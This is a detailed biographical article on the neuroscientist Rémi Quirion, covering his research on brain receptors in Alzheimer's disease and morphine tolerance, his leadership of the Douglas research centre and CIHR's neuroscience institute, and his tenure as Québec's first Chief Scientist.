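# Rémi Quirion: neuroscientist and first Chief Scientist of Québec

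## Training and research on brain receptors

Rémi Quirion, born on 9 January 1955 in Lac-Drolet, Québec, is a Canadian neuropharmacologist who studied how drugs and the brain's own signalling molecules act on nerve cells. From the mid-1990s he directed the research centre of the Douglas, a psychiatric hospital in Montréal affiliated with McGill University. For most of the 2000s he was also the first scientific director of the Institute of Neurosciences, Mental Health and Addiction, part of Canada's federal funder of health research. In 2011 he became the first Chief Scientist of Québec, advising the provincial government on science and heading its research funding agency, and he held the post until June 2026. In September 2021 he became president of the International Network for Governmental Science Advice, a worldwide association of science advisers and people who study their work.

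Quirion earned his doctorate in pharmacology at the Université de Sherbrooke in 1980. His thesis was on the role of neurotensin, a neuropeptide (a short chain of amino acids that nerve cells use as a signal), in brain and cardiovascular diseases. He then went to the US National Institute of Mental Health in Bethesda, Maryland, where he studied neuropeptides and how drugs of abuse act, including opiates such as morphine and the anaesthetic phencyclidine (PCP), according to the Canadian Medical Hall of Fame's *Rémi Quirion, PhD*. The Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Rémi Quirion* dates this postdoctoral training to 1983. He next moved to McGill's Department of Psychiatry and to the Douglas, where he soon began to build up the research centre.

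Both biographies credit him with over 750 publications and place him among the most cited neuroscientists in the world. The Hall of Fame inducted him in 2019, and the funding agency's biography dates from September 2021 or later, since it mentions his international presidency, yet both give the same round number. Neither gives a citation count or a ranking, and Quirion chaired the funding agency's boards, so the claim about citations is best read as a general statement of his standing. His involvement in these publications also varied widely. In biomedical papers, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually heads the laboratory. Quirion, who trained almost a hundred graduate students and postdoctoral fellows, appears in both positions and in between.

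### Finding receptors in brain tissue

A receptor is a protein, usually on a cell's surface, that a signalling molecule or drug binds to and acts through. Anything that binds to a receptor is called a ligand. Ligands called agonists switch the receptor on, as the natural signal does, while antagonists bind without switching it on and so block the natural signal. Most signalling molecules have several types of receptor, which are found in different places and can have opposite effects. A pharmacologist therefore learns little from finding acetylcholine in a brain region without also knowing which acetylcholine receptors are there.

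Quirion's group made heavy use of receptor autoradiography, a method for mapping receptors in the brain. The researcher freezes a brain, cuts it into very thin slices and mounts them on glass. The slices are then bathed in a solution of a ligand that contains a radioactive atom, often tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The ligand binds to its receptors, and a rinse removes most of what has not bound. The researcher then dries the slices and lays them against film for days or weeks. Radiation darkens the film wherever the ligand has bound, and the researcher measures how much is there by comparing the shades of grey with standards of known radioactivity.

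Some of the ligand sticks to things other than the receptor. To correct for this, the researcher puts a neighbouring slice in the same bath with a large excess of a non-radioactive drug that competes for the receptor. The drug occupies nearly all the receptor sites, so the radioactivity left on that slice is background, and subtracting it gives the signal from ligand bound to the receptor. Competing drugs that bind more strongly to one receptor type than another show which type the ligand has bound to.

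The same logic works in ground-up tissue, which gives a better count of receptors but doesn't show where they are. Poirier's patent *Apolipoprotein E polymorphism and treatment of Alzheimer's disease*, which draws on brains from the Douglas, describes such a procedure for one acetylcholine receptor. The tissue is incubated for an hour at 4 °C with 0.1 to 20 nanomolar radioactive ligand, with atropine as the competitor. Background came to as much as about 40% of the total, so the correction matters. Measurements at several concentrations fit the curve B = Bmax × L / (Kd + L), where B is the amount bound and L is the concentration of free ligand. Bmax is the total number of sites, and Kd is the concentration that fills half of them. If Bmax falls and Kd doesn't change, the tissue has lost receptors, but the remaining ones bind as tightly as before. These measurements don't show whether a receptor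 still works, and their accuracy depends on how selectively the ligand binds to a single receptor type.

### Acetylcholine and Alzheimer's disease

The cholinergic system consists of the nerve cells that signal with acetylcholine. Many of them lie at the base of the forebrain and send fibres to the cortex and to the hippocampus, a region essential for memory. Alzheimer's disease destroys many of these cells, which lowers levels of choline acetyltransferase, the enzyme that makes acetylcholine. Drugs that raise acetylcholine need receptors for it to act on, so treatment also depends on how the disease affects the receptors. Acetylcholine receptors fall into two families, nicotinic and muscarinic, and the muscarinic family has five subtypes, M1 to M5.

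*Differential alteration of various cholinergic markers in cortical and subcortical regions* (Araujo, Lapchak and colleagues, 1988), on which Quirion was the last author, compared the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's disease with those of controls. The enzyme that makes acetylcholine was far below normal in the cortex, the hippocampus and the nucleus basalis of Meynert, where many of the cholinergic cells lie. Nicotinic sites and apparent M2 muscarinic sites were fewer in the cortex and hippocampus. M1 sites were unchanged in most regions and slightly more numerous in the hippocampus. Quirion led the follow-up, *Muscarinic receptor subtypes in human neurodegenerative disorders* (Quirion, Aubert and colleagues, 1989), which found the same loss of M2 but not M1 sites with a second M2 ligand. This was a useful check because neither ligand was certain to bind only M2.

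In *Cholinergic markers in Alzheimer disease and the autoregulation of acetylcholine release*, a single-author paper, Quirion (1993) attributed the loss of M2 receptors and the survival of M1 receptors to their different positions. M2 and nicotinic receptors declined in step with the enzyme in both Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, which suggested that they sit on the nerve endings that release acetylcholine and disappear with them. Receptors in that position let a nerve ending sense its own output. Drug experiments indicated that the nicotinic receptors increase release and M2 receptors reduce it. This suggested a possible treatment, since blocking M2 should make the surviving endings release more acetylcholine.

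Other laboratories confirmed some of the post-mortem findings. In *A postmortem study of brain nicotinic receptors in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease*, Rinne, Myllykylä and colleagues (1991) also found fewer nicotinic receptors in both diseases, with Kd unchanged. However, they saw the loss in the caudate nucleus too, whereas Araujo's group had found subcortical regions spared. *Differential regulation of molecular subtypes of muscarinic receptors in Alzheimer's disease*, which used antibodies that recognise each receptor protein, supported the loss of M2 but also found reduced M1 protein, even where ligand binding appeared normal. Poirier's measurements on tissue from the Douglas brain bank showed no change in M2 in either the hippocampus or the temporal cortex. The evidence is firm for the loss of the enzyme but mixed for the loss of M2, which is still likely.

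Quirion's group tested the treatment idea in old rats. In *Facilitation of acetylcholine release and cognitive performance by an M(2)-muscarinic receptor antagonist*, Quirion, Wilson and colleagues (1995) sorted Long-Evans rats aged 24 to 25 months by their performance in the Morris swim maze, a pool in which a rat must learn and remember the location of a submerged platform. The rats that did well and those that did badly had similar levels of the enzyme that makes acetylcholine, of M1 sites and of the sites through which nerve endings take up choline. But the impaired rats had more M2 sites in parts of the cortex and hippocampus, and this increase accompanied weaker acetylcholine release in the living brain. BIBN-99, an M2 antagonist from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, restored both release and maze performance, more so at higher doses. It also reversed the amnesia that scopolamine,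 a drug that blocks muscarinic receptors, causes in young animals. Aubert (1995), one of the co-authors, reported a companion comparison that included six-month-old rats and also found that M2 binding rose in various brain areas while the other markers stayed level.

The antagonist result is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not quite prove that excess M2 caused the memory impairment. Extra acetylcholine might help a forgetful rat whatever the cause of its forgetfulness, as the scopolamine result suggests. Applying the finding to patients is a bigger problem. The impaired rats had a normal amount of the enzyme and too much M2, meaning that their nerve endings were intact but M2 was strongly inhibiting acetylcholine release. The Alzheimer's brains had lost the enzyme and, in most of the studies, M2 as well, so blocking M2 would do little because the nerve endings themselves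 were gone.

The animal finding held up fairly well. Vannucchi (1997) restored old rats' performance in two other memory tests with a different antagonist, one that may also act on M4. Carey, Billard and colleagues (2001), in *SCH 57790, a selective muscarinic M(2) receptor antagonist, releases acetylcholine*, extended the approach to monkeys. Rowe, O'Donnell and colleagues (2003), in *Long-term effects of BIBN-99, a selective muscarinic M2 receptor antagonist*, with Quirion as last author, again saw better spatial memory in impaired old rats. *Impaired object-location learning and recognition memory but enhanced sustained attention* had less encouraging results in mice born without M2 receptors. Their attention was better than normal, but they did worse on some tests of learning and memory. Lacking the receptor for life is different from receiving a drug that blocks it in old age, but the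 result does suggest that M2 does more than limit acetylcholine release. The drugs that doctors came to prescribe for Alzheimer's disease raise acetylcholine in another way, by inhibiting the enzyme that breaks it down.

Tacrine, one of the first of those inhibitors, helped some patients much more than others. In 1995 Judes Poirier, a colleague at McGill, published a paper, co-authored by Quirion, that proposed a genetic explanation. The gene, APOE, codes for a protein that carries cholesterol and other fats between cells. One of its three common variants, APOE4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Some of those fats supply the choline that nerve cells use to make acetylcholine, so a variant that carried them poorly might leave the cholinergic system undersupplied.

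In work described in his patent, Poirier examined frozen tissue from 84 people with Alzheimer's disease and 14 controls. The more copies of APOE4 a person had, the less acetylcholine-making enzyme remained in the hippocampus and temporal cortex, and most patients without APOE4 had near-normal levels. Nicotinic receptors followed the same pattern. He then went back to a 30-week tacrine trial and determined the APOE variants of patients in the group whose dose had risen to 160 mg a day. More than 85% of those without APOE4 had improved on a standard Alzheimer's rating scale, while 60% of those with it had got worse. In the patent, Poirier proposed testing for APOE4 to identify patients likely to benefit from drugs that boost acetylcholine, and he named BIBN-99 among the candidate drugs.

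The analysis is weak because it left out the patients on placebo. If people with APOE4 do worse over 30 weeks with or without a drug, the same split would appear. Later trials suggest that this explains a good part of the split. *APOE-ɛ4 Carrier Status and Donepezil Response in Patients with Alzheimer’s Disease* pooled three 12-week trials of donepezil, a newer drug of the same class, with genetic data on 165 treated patients and 170 on placebo. Donepezil beat placebo by 2.34 points on an 85-point scale in APOE4 carriers and by 1.71 points in everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the placebo group, non-carriers improved by 2.38 points and carriers by only 0.60. These trials were short and tested a different drug from tacrine, but Farlow, Lahiri and Poirier had already reported in *Neurology* in 1998 that they found no reliable overall difference by genotype among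 528 patients from the tacrine trial. The benefit did look twice as large in patients without APOE4, and there were signs that the gap was confined to women.

The autopsy finding has also failed to generalise. Corey-Bloom, Tiraboschi and colleagues (2000), in *E4 allele dosage does not predict cholinergic activity or synapse loss*, measured the enzyme in the frontal cortex of 182 patients and found it lower in people with two copies of APOE4 or none than in people with one. The frontal cortex is not one of the regions Poirier studied, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple dose effect. The more general idea that the state of a patient's cholinergic system affects what these drugs can do has lasted. The review *Predictors of response to acetylcholinesterase inhibitors in dementia* links a good response to a marked cholinergic deficit in patients who still have working cholinergic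 cells, with the warning that studies define "response" in very different ways.

### Neuropeptide Y

Neuropeptide Y is a chain of 36 amino acids and one of the most abundant peptides in the brain. It acts through several receptors, chiefly Y1, Y2, Y4 and Y5, and so poses much the same problem as acetylcholine. Y2, like M2, often sits on nerve endings and limits transmitter release, so blocking Y2 and activating Y1 can have similar effects, while a drug that acts on every subtype may do nothing useful. Researchers therefore have to work out where each receptor lies before they can connect the peptide with anxiety, depression or memory.

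The Canadian Medical Hall of Fame counts this among Quirion's three main lines of research and credits his work at the Douglas with helping to clarify the peptide's role in depression and memory. This tribute is better evidence that colleagues valued the work than that its findings are well established.

### CGRP, pain and tolerance to morphine

Calcitonin gene-related peptide (CGRP) is a neuropeptide of 37 amino acids. Researchers discovered it in 1982 and realised over the next few years that it occurs mainly in sensory nerves and powerfully widens small blood vessels (Brain, Russo and Hay, 2022, *Calcitonin Gene-Related Peptide*). It promotes pain in the spinal cord, where sensory nerves pass their signals on towards the brain.

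The main tool for studying the CGRP receptor was a fragment of CGRP itself. The peptide's first seven amino acids form a small ring that activates the receptor, and much of the remaining chain binds to it. *Research Progress in Calcitonin Gene-Related Peptide and Bone Repair* explains that without the ring, the remaining fragment, CGRP(8-37), still occupies the receptor but no longer activates it, which makes it an antagonist. The fragment also helped pharmacologists classify receptors. Aiyar (2001), in *Overview of Calcitonin Gene-Related Peptide and Its Receptor*, describes a division into two types, CGRP1 and CGRP2, based on how various altered forms of the peptide behaved, with CGRP(8-37) as an antagonist at CGRP1. The current account, given in *Lipidated Calcitonin Gene-Related Peptide (CGRP) Peptide Antagonists Retain CGRP Receptor Activity*, is more complicated. The main CGRP receptor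 is a pair of proteins, one of which also forms part of the receptors for a related peptide, adrenomedullin, and CGRP also activates one of the receptors for the hormone amylin.

Quirion's group used the fragment to address morphine tolerance, in which patients who take the drug for a long time need larger and larger doses for the same relief. The group examined a range of neuropeptides in the spinal cords of morphine-tolerant rats, including neuropeptide Y and neurotensin (the subject of Quirion's thesis), and found selective changes in CGRP. This suggested that under constant morphine, sensory nerves build up more of a pain-promoting signal, which the drug has to work against. If so, blocking CGRP should preserve morphine's effect.

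*A calcitonin gene-related peptide receptor antagonist prevents the development of tolerance* (1996) reported that blocking CGRP receptors prevented morphine tolerance in rats. Menard was first author and Quirion last. Khem Jhamandas's laboratory at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, then took up the work with Quirion as a collaborator. In *Blockade and reversal of spinal morphine tolerance* (2000), Powell, Ma and colleagues, with Quirion fifth of six authors, tested CGRP(8-37) and a new non-peptide antagonist, BIBN4096BS, and found that an antagonist could also reverse tolerance that had already developed. In 2001 Trang, Quirion and Jhamandas found that long-term morphine raised CGRP in the spinal cord whether the rats received the drug there or systemically, and that CGRP(8-37) prevented and reversed this rise.

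The effect is less likely to be a quirk of one compound because two antagonists with quite different chemistry produced it. CGRP may still be only one step in the process. For the 2008 paper *Mechanisms underlying increase in levels and effects of adrenomedullin in morphine tolerance*, Chabot, Hong and colleagues, with Quirion as last author, gave rats 20 micrograms of morphine a day into the spinal fluid for six days. CGRP rose as expected, but an antagonist of adrenomedullin stopped the rise completely. Either adrenomedullin acts earlier in the process than CGRP, or the antagonists are not selective enough, which is possible because the two peptides' receptors share a component.

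Drugs that block CGRP reached patients from 2018 on as migraine treatments, but they came from other laboratories and a different line of research, on blood vessels in the head. BIBN4096BS was a Boehringer Ingelheim compound. *New CGRP Antagonists* (Doods and Schindler, 2001), written at the company, called it the only potent CGRP antagonist yet described, which suggests that CGRP(8-37) had limits as a starting point for a medicine. Henri Doods also co-authored the morphine study of 2000 and the M2 study of 1995. For both, the company supplied the molecule, and Quirion and his collaborators studied its effects in animals. The morphine idea is still open. *A Pharmacological Review of Calcitonin Gene-Related Peptide Biologics and Future Use* (2023) proposes adding the new CGRP blockers to existing treatments for chronic pain, and its discussion of opioid tolerance refers back to Menard's work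 in rats.

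## Directing the Douglas centre and Canada's brain research institute

The Douglas recruited Quirion when he was 28, and in 1983 he set up its Neuroscience Division with five employees. Two psychiatrists, N. P. Vasavan Nair and Samarthji Lal, had founded the hospital's research centre in 1979. *Les Lauréats 2004*, the Québec government's booklet on that year's prizewinners, therefore gives Quirion too much credit when it says the hospital asked him to create a research centre from scratch (Beaucage, de Billy and colleagues, 2004).

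According to the hospital's annual report, *Rapport annuel 2003-2004* (Lassonde and Schmidt, 2004), the hospital contributed only C$200,000 to the founders' work at the start of the 1980s, and the hospital's head raised more. Volunteers for clinical studies were also scarce, so the founders tried drugs on themselves before giving them to patients. But Nair and Lal had drawn up a plan for three research sections, each with its own head, and in 1980 Lal had started Canada's first brain bank.

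Accounts differ on when Quirion took over the whole centre. Lassonde and Schmidt, writing while he was in the post, give 1995, as does the Douglas Research Centre's *History*. Biographies from HEC Montréal and the Canadian Academy of Health Sciences list him as director from 1996 to 2011. The hospital's own date of 1995 is the better one for his appointment, though he may have started some months later. He began coordinating a mental health research network for Québec's health research fund in 1994, which may explain why that year sometimes appears too.

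As director he looked for people who studied the biology of mental illness and were willing and able to work with clinicians. He told the McGill Reporter (*Profs to head health institutes*, 2000) that the Douglas had put basic scientists, clinicians, social workers and medical anthropologists in one building, where they "began to learn each other's language". In 1997 the centre won an endowed chair in schizophrenia studies, which went to the geneticist Guy Rouleau and paid for a laboratory on the genetics of mental disorders. The centre added a suicide research group and a brain imaging group in 2003, and in 2008 it opened a facility for studying how genes and environment affect mental health.

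By 2004 the centre had an annual budget of C$15 million, about 60 researchers and 140 students. It had just renovated 20,000 square feet of space with money from the Canada Foundation for Innovation, the Québec health ministry and the hospital's foundation. Quirion's history of the centre, *From humble beginnings* (2005), lists over 45 principal investigators and 180 trainees among more than 300 staff. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of a researcher. The centre now has 62 full researchers, 253 graduate students and C$32 million in research grants, according to the Douglas Research Centre's *About us*, so most of the growth since 2004 has been in students and funding.

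It is harder to tell how much of the earlier growth is due to Quirion's directorship. The C$200,000 was only the hospital's contribution, while the C$15 million was the whole budget, and the five employees in 1983 worked in a single division. These starting figures also all date from Nair's time as director. David Eidelman, McGill's dean of medicine, told Branswell (2019), in *Quebec's chief scientist headed to hall of fame*, that the centre's success was "largely a function" of Quirion's work, but he was paying tribute to a colleague about to receive an award. The centre's *History* also credits Nair and Lal with recruiting leading scientists, and by 2005 an associate director, Michael Meaney, was handling recruitment and strategy.

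### The scientific director's job

In December 2000 the federal health minister introduced Quirion as one of 13 founding scientific directors at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR). CIHR had just replaced the Medical Research Council of Canada as the federal funder of health research, with C$402 million for its first year and C$533 million for the next. Quirion would lead its Institute of Neurosciences, Mental Health and Addiction (INMHA) while remaining director at the Douglas.

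CIHR's institutes have no laboratories of their own. Each worked from its director's university, with an advisory board of researchers and outsiders. INMHA had its head office at the Douglas and a staff of eight, including Quirion and one member in Stockholm who handled international relations.

Most of CIHR's money went out through open competitions, in which researchers proposed their own projects and other scientists judged them. A scientific director did not choose the winners, but he and his board could decide how to use a much smaller strategic budget. At INMHA, the board outlined a theme and invited researchers, charities, officials and companies to a workshop to identify gaps. The staff then wrote a call for proposals, and CIHR's central office or a partner organisation usually ran the competition. This separation mattered because Quirion still ran a centre whose scientists applied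 for such grants. Patricia Boksa and Gustavo Turecki of the Douglas were among the winners in programmes that INMHA helped fund.

INMHA's *Annual Report 2004-2005* (2005) lists C$6.8 million in strategic grants and awards for the year. CIHR's *Internal Assessment for 2011 International Review* puts the institute's annual budget at C$7 million in 2005 and C$8.5 million in 2010. In 2009–10 CIHR as a whole spent about C$173 million on grants in INMHA's fields, some of which also counted towards other institutes. INMHA's own budget was about a twentieth of that, so a director who wanted to change a field had to get others to spend their money on it. INMHA's running costs reflected this, with conferences and workshops the largest item in 2004–05 at C$427,000. Running costs that year came to C$1.1 million, more than the C$0.7 million available.

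### Three fields in one institute

In CIHR's *Movers, Shakers, and Pioneers*, a retrospective on the founding directors, Quirion recalls persuading the board and CIHR's president to put neuroscience, mental health and addiction in one institute rather than two or three. The institute already had its full name when the minister introduced him, so he must have made this case before or just as he took office. By CIHR's count, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) divides the same fields among six institutes.

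He argued that all three fields need to understand how the brain works, and that researchers who work across them may find treatments that each group would miss alone. He also argued that many people with a mental illness have an addiction or a neurological disorder as well, and that a combination of conditions can change both the symptoms and the response to treatment. A funder that deals with one condition at a time will tend to overlook these patients. INMHA made such combinations one of its priorities.

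Quirion himself acknowledged in 2000 that a basic neuroscientist might well ask why he should worry about schizophrenia. Three fields in one institute could cooperate more easily, but they had to share one budget, which was similar to those of the other institutes even though INMHA's research community was unusually large. Some of its researchers complained about this, and an international panel that reviewed CIHR in 2006 recommended more funding for the institute. There was also a risk that neuroscience, already strong in Canada, would gain more from the merger than the other two fields.

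### Regenerative medicine and training

The institute's first strategic plan, for 2001 to 2005, came out of consultations at more than 30 universities and research centres. It gave priority to four areas: disorders that occur together; repair of the brain, spinal cord and senses; early life and the first episodes of brain disorders; and addiction, particularly to nicotine. Quirion's team kept all four in the second plan, reasoning that less than four years was too short for the first programmes to affect anyone's health.

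INMHA could support larger programmes on a small budget by sharing the cost with partners, as it did with the Regenerative Medicine and Nanomedicine Initiative. Regenerative medicine tries to repair or replace damaged tissue, and nanomedicine works at the scale of cells and molecules. INMHA and CIHR's Institute of Genetics launched the programme in 2003. The first competition committed C$12.3 million to five pilot projects and eight new teams. For the next call, in June 2004, eight CIHR institutes pooled funds with 11 outside partners, including the Canadian Space Agency and the Heart and Stroke Foundation.

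One of the first teams, led by the eye surgeon Isabelle Brunette at the Université de Montréal, worked on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the cells lining its inner surface fail, the patient feels pain and eventually goes blind. The team adapted a laser with extremely short pulses to let surgeons cut only the layers of donor cornea needed to replace the diseased ones. It also rebuilt corneas from a patient's own cells and transplanted them into a living eye. By the time of CIHR's internal assessment, the team was discussing approval of its engineered cornea with Health Canada, the federal regulator.

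By December 2010, well after Quirion had left, the programme had secured C$82.3 million. INMHA had contributed 11.2% of the total, and 46.8% of the grant money went to projects relevant to its fields. For each dollar it contributed, those fields received just over three from other funders. CIHR presents this ratio as a success, and it is a good return for a small institute. But some of the partners might have paid for similar projects anyway, so the three extra dollars were not necessarily new money for brain research.

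Training took an even larger share of the budget. CIHR offered universities up to C$300,000 a year for six years to run programmes that trained young researchers across disciplines. INMHA supported 18 of these programmes, more than any other institute, and spent about a third of its 2004–05 budget on them, according to Salter's *STIHR Grants* (2006). The institute also gave a Brain Star award every two weeks to a student or trainee who had published a notable paper.

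INMHA put smaller sums into neuroethics, the study of ethical questions that brain research raises. It called for proposals in 2003, when the field was very new, and funded a team at Dalhousie University studying the ethics of brain imaging. It later paid for a chair at the University of British Columbia. In all, it invested more than C$3.2 million in the field.

### The 2011 evaluation

The fullest outside assessment of the institute is CIHR's *Expert Review Team Report for Institute of Neurosciences, Mental Health and Addiction* (2011). Trevor Robbins, a Cambridge neuroscientist, led the review with two colleagues from American universities. They looked mainly at the previous five years, which included the end of Quirion's term and the start of Anthony Phillips's. Phillips, who had chaired the advisory board, became scientific director on 1 April 2009.

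The reviewers were confident that INMHA was fulfilling its mandate in basic neuroscience, and they praised both directors for their leadership. They singled out regenerative medicine, neuroethics and a partnership with China that had funded 89 teams. In mental health, they found growing engagement but "no evidence to date of a transformative effect". INMHA had helped to establish the Mental Health Commission of Canada in 2007, but the reviewers saw no obvious collaboration with it afterwards, even though Quirion and Phillips both sat on the commission's scientific committee. In addiction research, INMHA had supported the evaluation of Insite in Vancouver, North America's first medically supervised injection site, and the evaluation produced more than 30 journal articles. But the institute had not connected Canada's strong laboratory research on addiction with treatment programmes.

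Training drew the sharpest criticism. The reviewers had no information on where the institute's PhD trainees had gone, so they could not tell whether the programmes had worked. New research teams lacked continuity because INMHA gave them one-off grants, after which they had to return to an open competition that funded only 17% of applications. The institute did award 85 one-year bridging grants to researchers who had narrowly missed out, and Phillips told the reviewers that 70% of them later won funding.

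Publication figures partly support the favourable view of neuroscience. Canada ranked fifth in the world for neuroscience papers in 2003–2008 and fourth for how often they were cited, and output grew faster than it had before INMHA existed. The number of mental health papers grew by 47%, compared with 30% for neuroscience, which suggests that mental health was not simply losing out within the merged institute. But CIHR's whole budget was rising over the same years, so it is unclear from these figures how much INMHA contributed. For example, Canadian pain research led the world in average citations in 2003–2008, but it had also done so in 1997–2002, before CIHR's grants could have had much effect, and INMHA had never made pain a strategic priority.

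### McGill, Alzheimer's disease and his students

When he left INMHA, Quirion became vice-dean for life sciences and strategic initiatives in McGill's Faculty of Medicine and the university's senior adviser on health sciences research. According to McGill's profile of him, he led and represented the faculty's research as vice-dean, and advised on major projects across the life sciences as senior adviser. Eidelman, an admiring colleague, said that Quirion had set the agenda for health research at the university.

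He also became executive director of CIHR's international strategy for joint research on Alzheimer's disease and related disorders, a subject he knew from his work on the cholinergic system. In September 2010 CIHR signed a five-year agreement with China's national science foundation that included C$4 million for a large joint project on Alzheimer's disease, with a comparable amount from the Chinese side. The agreement extended a partnership that INMHA had led since 2005, when Quirion was its director. In February 2011 CIHR's reviewers thought it was too early to assess its work on the disease with the Alzheimer Society. Within five months Quirion had left both the strategy and the vice-deanship to become Chief Scientist of Québec.

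His directorship at the Douglas ended at the same time. The centre had an interim director when it named Brigitte Kieffer as his permanent successor in October 2013, according to McGill Health e-News' *Brigitte Kieffer named new scientific director of the Douglas Institute Research Centre* (2013). The Douglas Research Centre announced his return in September 2026, a few months after he left the Québec post.

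When Branswell asked what made him proudest in his research career, Quirion mentioned building up the Douglas, "but even more so, it's my students". Counts of his students vary with the date and with who is included. Beaucage and colleagues reported more than 60 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows in 2004, and McGill's profile, written a few years later, lists over 20 PhD students and 50 postdoctoral fellows. Branswell wrote of about 80 former graduate students around the world. If the Hall of Fame's total of almost a hundred is right, Branswell's figure must include some of the postdoctoral fellows.

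## Chief Scientist of Québec, 2011 to 2026

The office of Chief Scientist began as a small part of a law to cut public spending. The Québec government introduced Bill 130 in November 2010 to carry out a four-year savings plan, and the National Assembly, the provincial legislature, passed it in June 2011. Much of *Bill 130* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2011) abolishes or merges public bodies, including the Conseil de la science et de la technologie, an advisory council whose work moved to the economic development ministry. In *Pour mieux soutenir la recherche financée par les fonds publics*, Acfas, an association that promotes science in French, traced the council to its own 1962 proposal and recalled its deep reservations about the reform.

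The law required the chief scientist to advise the economic development minister on "the development of research and science", chair the boards of the province's three research funds, and manage the funds' staff and money. The funds, together called the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), cover nature and technology, health, and society and culture. The law also created the post of scientific director at each fund to ensure that its activities ran properly.

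The law originally gave Quirion the job of advising on the development of research, meaning how much the government spends on science and how it organises that spending. It did not mention advising other ministers on matters such as epidemics or floods. Quirion says he did this from the start, but the legislature added it to the law only in 2024.

Under Bill 130, a committee had to approve at least three candidates before the government chose a chief scientist. The first appointment was exempt, so the government could choose Quirion directly. Piron and Bernatchez (2011), in *Lettre ouverte au scientifique en chef du Québec*, date his appointment to 1 July 2011, and a brief by Quirion and the Fonds de recherche du Québec (2024) gives 1 September as his start date. Biographies that give July, such as the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Dr. Rémi Quirion*, probably use the appointment date.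 Piron and Bernatchez, both university researchers, wrote their open letter to protest that Quirion would give his first public speech, on 6 October, to Montréal's chamber of commerce rather than to scientists.

### Advising politicians

In *I shaped this role as I went along*, a University Affairs interview from the end of his tenure, Quirion recalls that "at the beginning there was nothing, not even a job description". The minister wanted one person who could answer questions, instead of having to contact several universities. Quirion phoned colleagues in England, Australia and New Zealand to ask what they did when a politician called. They taught him to answer quickly, suggest ways forward and not get invested in the outcome. The decision belonged to elected officials, who also have to consider social and economic effects.

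He also had to convince politicians that he wasn't looking for headlines. He served under 12 or 13 ministers in 14 years, by his count, and under four governments from three parties by 2024, according to the brief he wrote with the Fonds de recherche du Québec. An adviser who had campaigned for one minister's decision would have struggled to win the next one's trust.

Outsiders can rarely tell what he advised or whether it made a difference. The clearest example of his influence comes from more public work. In 2020, at the request of the minister responsible for higher education, he chaired a committee on the future of Québec's universities. It recommended legal protection for academic freedom, and the province passed a law on the subject in 2022. He also told University Affairs that he had supported the creation of a climate advisory committee, now enshrined in law, though the environment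 minister had requested it.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the premier asked Quirion in a meeting with officials what scientists knew about the virus. "Nothing," Quirion replied. The premier said he couldn't tell a press conference that, because people would panic. Quirion remembers it as a difficult moment.

Judged by his own rules, Quirion's answer was quick and left the premier to decide what to tell the public, but it offered no way forward. An adviser who doesn't know the answer can still say which precautions make sense and when better evidence should arrive. Quirion may have done so later in the meeting, but his short account, given about five years afterwards, doesn't cover that. The account is good evidence that he was willing to admit ignorance to a politician who wanted something else, though it provides little evidence about the quality of his pandemic advice overall.

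The pandemic also made him more visible, despite his rule about headlines. When he appeared on the popular talk show *Tout le monde en parle*, so many people visited the FRQ's website that it crashed. He concluded that a researcher reaches a far wider audience this way than through a paper in *Nature*. He also thought that some ministries had discovered Québec's researchers, though he was unsure whether their interest had lasted.

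### Scientists in ministries and town halls

One adviser can't follow every decision in a government, so Quirion's office began placing other scientists closer to decision-makers. Its scientist-in-residence programme places someone with a doctorate in a ministry for a year to work on a complex problem. The office's annual report for 2024–25 (Scientifique en chef du Québec, 2026) lists eight residents that year, at the National Assembly and in ministries including health, education and agriculture. The office also trained 20 researchers in science advice, each of whom took an initiative to municipal or provincial decision-makers.

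Quirion argued for municipal science advisers in a 2021 open letter. Gatineau then set up an outside scientific council with its local university, and Sorel-Tracy appointed a chief science adviser, according to the 2023–24 report of the Scientifique en chef du Québec (2025). By the following year, about a dozen municipalities or municipal bodies had advisers, including Mirabel, Contrecœur and the metropolitan community of Québec City. The Scientifique en chef du Québec calls the province a pioneer in municipal science advice.

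The idea had spread, but these numbers don't measure whether towns or ministries made better decisions. The office had begun to look into this, and in November 2024 its forum on science and policy published a study by the public administration school ÉNAP of how Québec's civil service uses evidence. A second phase, planned for autumn 2025, was to examine the effects of particular mechanisms.

Two FRQ programmes were meant for the wider public. Dialogue pays researchers to explain their work in articles, videos or blogs. Engagement, launched in 2019 on Quirion's initiative, lets people with no scientific training propose a research question and work on it with a researcher. Quirion admitted that such projects take longer to set up, but he valued them as a way to show people how science works.

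### Running the research funder

The FRQ was by far the larger organisation in Quirion's charge, with about 120 employees in Montréal and Québec City. The province's innovation strategy for 2022–2027 gave it nearly C$1.2 billion, or about C$240 million a year. According to the FRQ's brief, this was 13% more than the previous strategy and included a permanent increase in the base budget that would reach C$18 million a year. In 2023 the government added C$50 million over five years to raise the value of scholarships.

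About 40% of the FRQ's budget goes to students and early-career researchers. According to the brief, 40% also goes to some 130 research centres, institutes and networks, where scientists prepare joint projects and then apply for federal grants. Québec has 23% of Canada's professors and, in 2020–21, won 27% of federal research grants, worth C$724 million. The FRQ credits its centres with part of this success. That is plausible, but Québec's share in the brief is 26% to 28% over the past twenty years, so the province was already doing well long before Quirion became Chief Scientist.

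The change during his tenure is clearer in the kind of research the FRQ supported. He promoted projects that joined researchers from different fields, including through Audace, a programme for risky ideas. The FRQ joined Coalition S, a group of funders that want immediate free access to the papers they pay for. In April 2025, it began to introduce a descriptive CV for applicants, as part of a move towards judging research quality by more than numbers. It also supports about sixty French-language journals in the humanities and social sciences. In December 2024, it called for proposals to create four more, mainly in other fields.

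Quirion still thought Québec spent too little on research. He told University Affairs that the province spent 2.2% of its GDP on it, the highest share in Canada but short of the common goal of 3%. He wanted to compare Québec with South Korea or Switzerland rather than Toronto or Vancouver.

### The merger of the three funds

On 7 February 2024 the economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, introduced Bill 44, which merged the three funds and made the chief scientist president and chief executive of the new one. In the Québec government's announcement, Fitzgibbon said a single fund would get the most out of links between fields.

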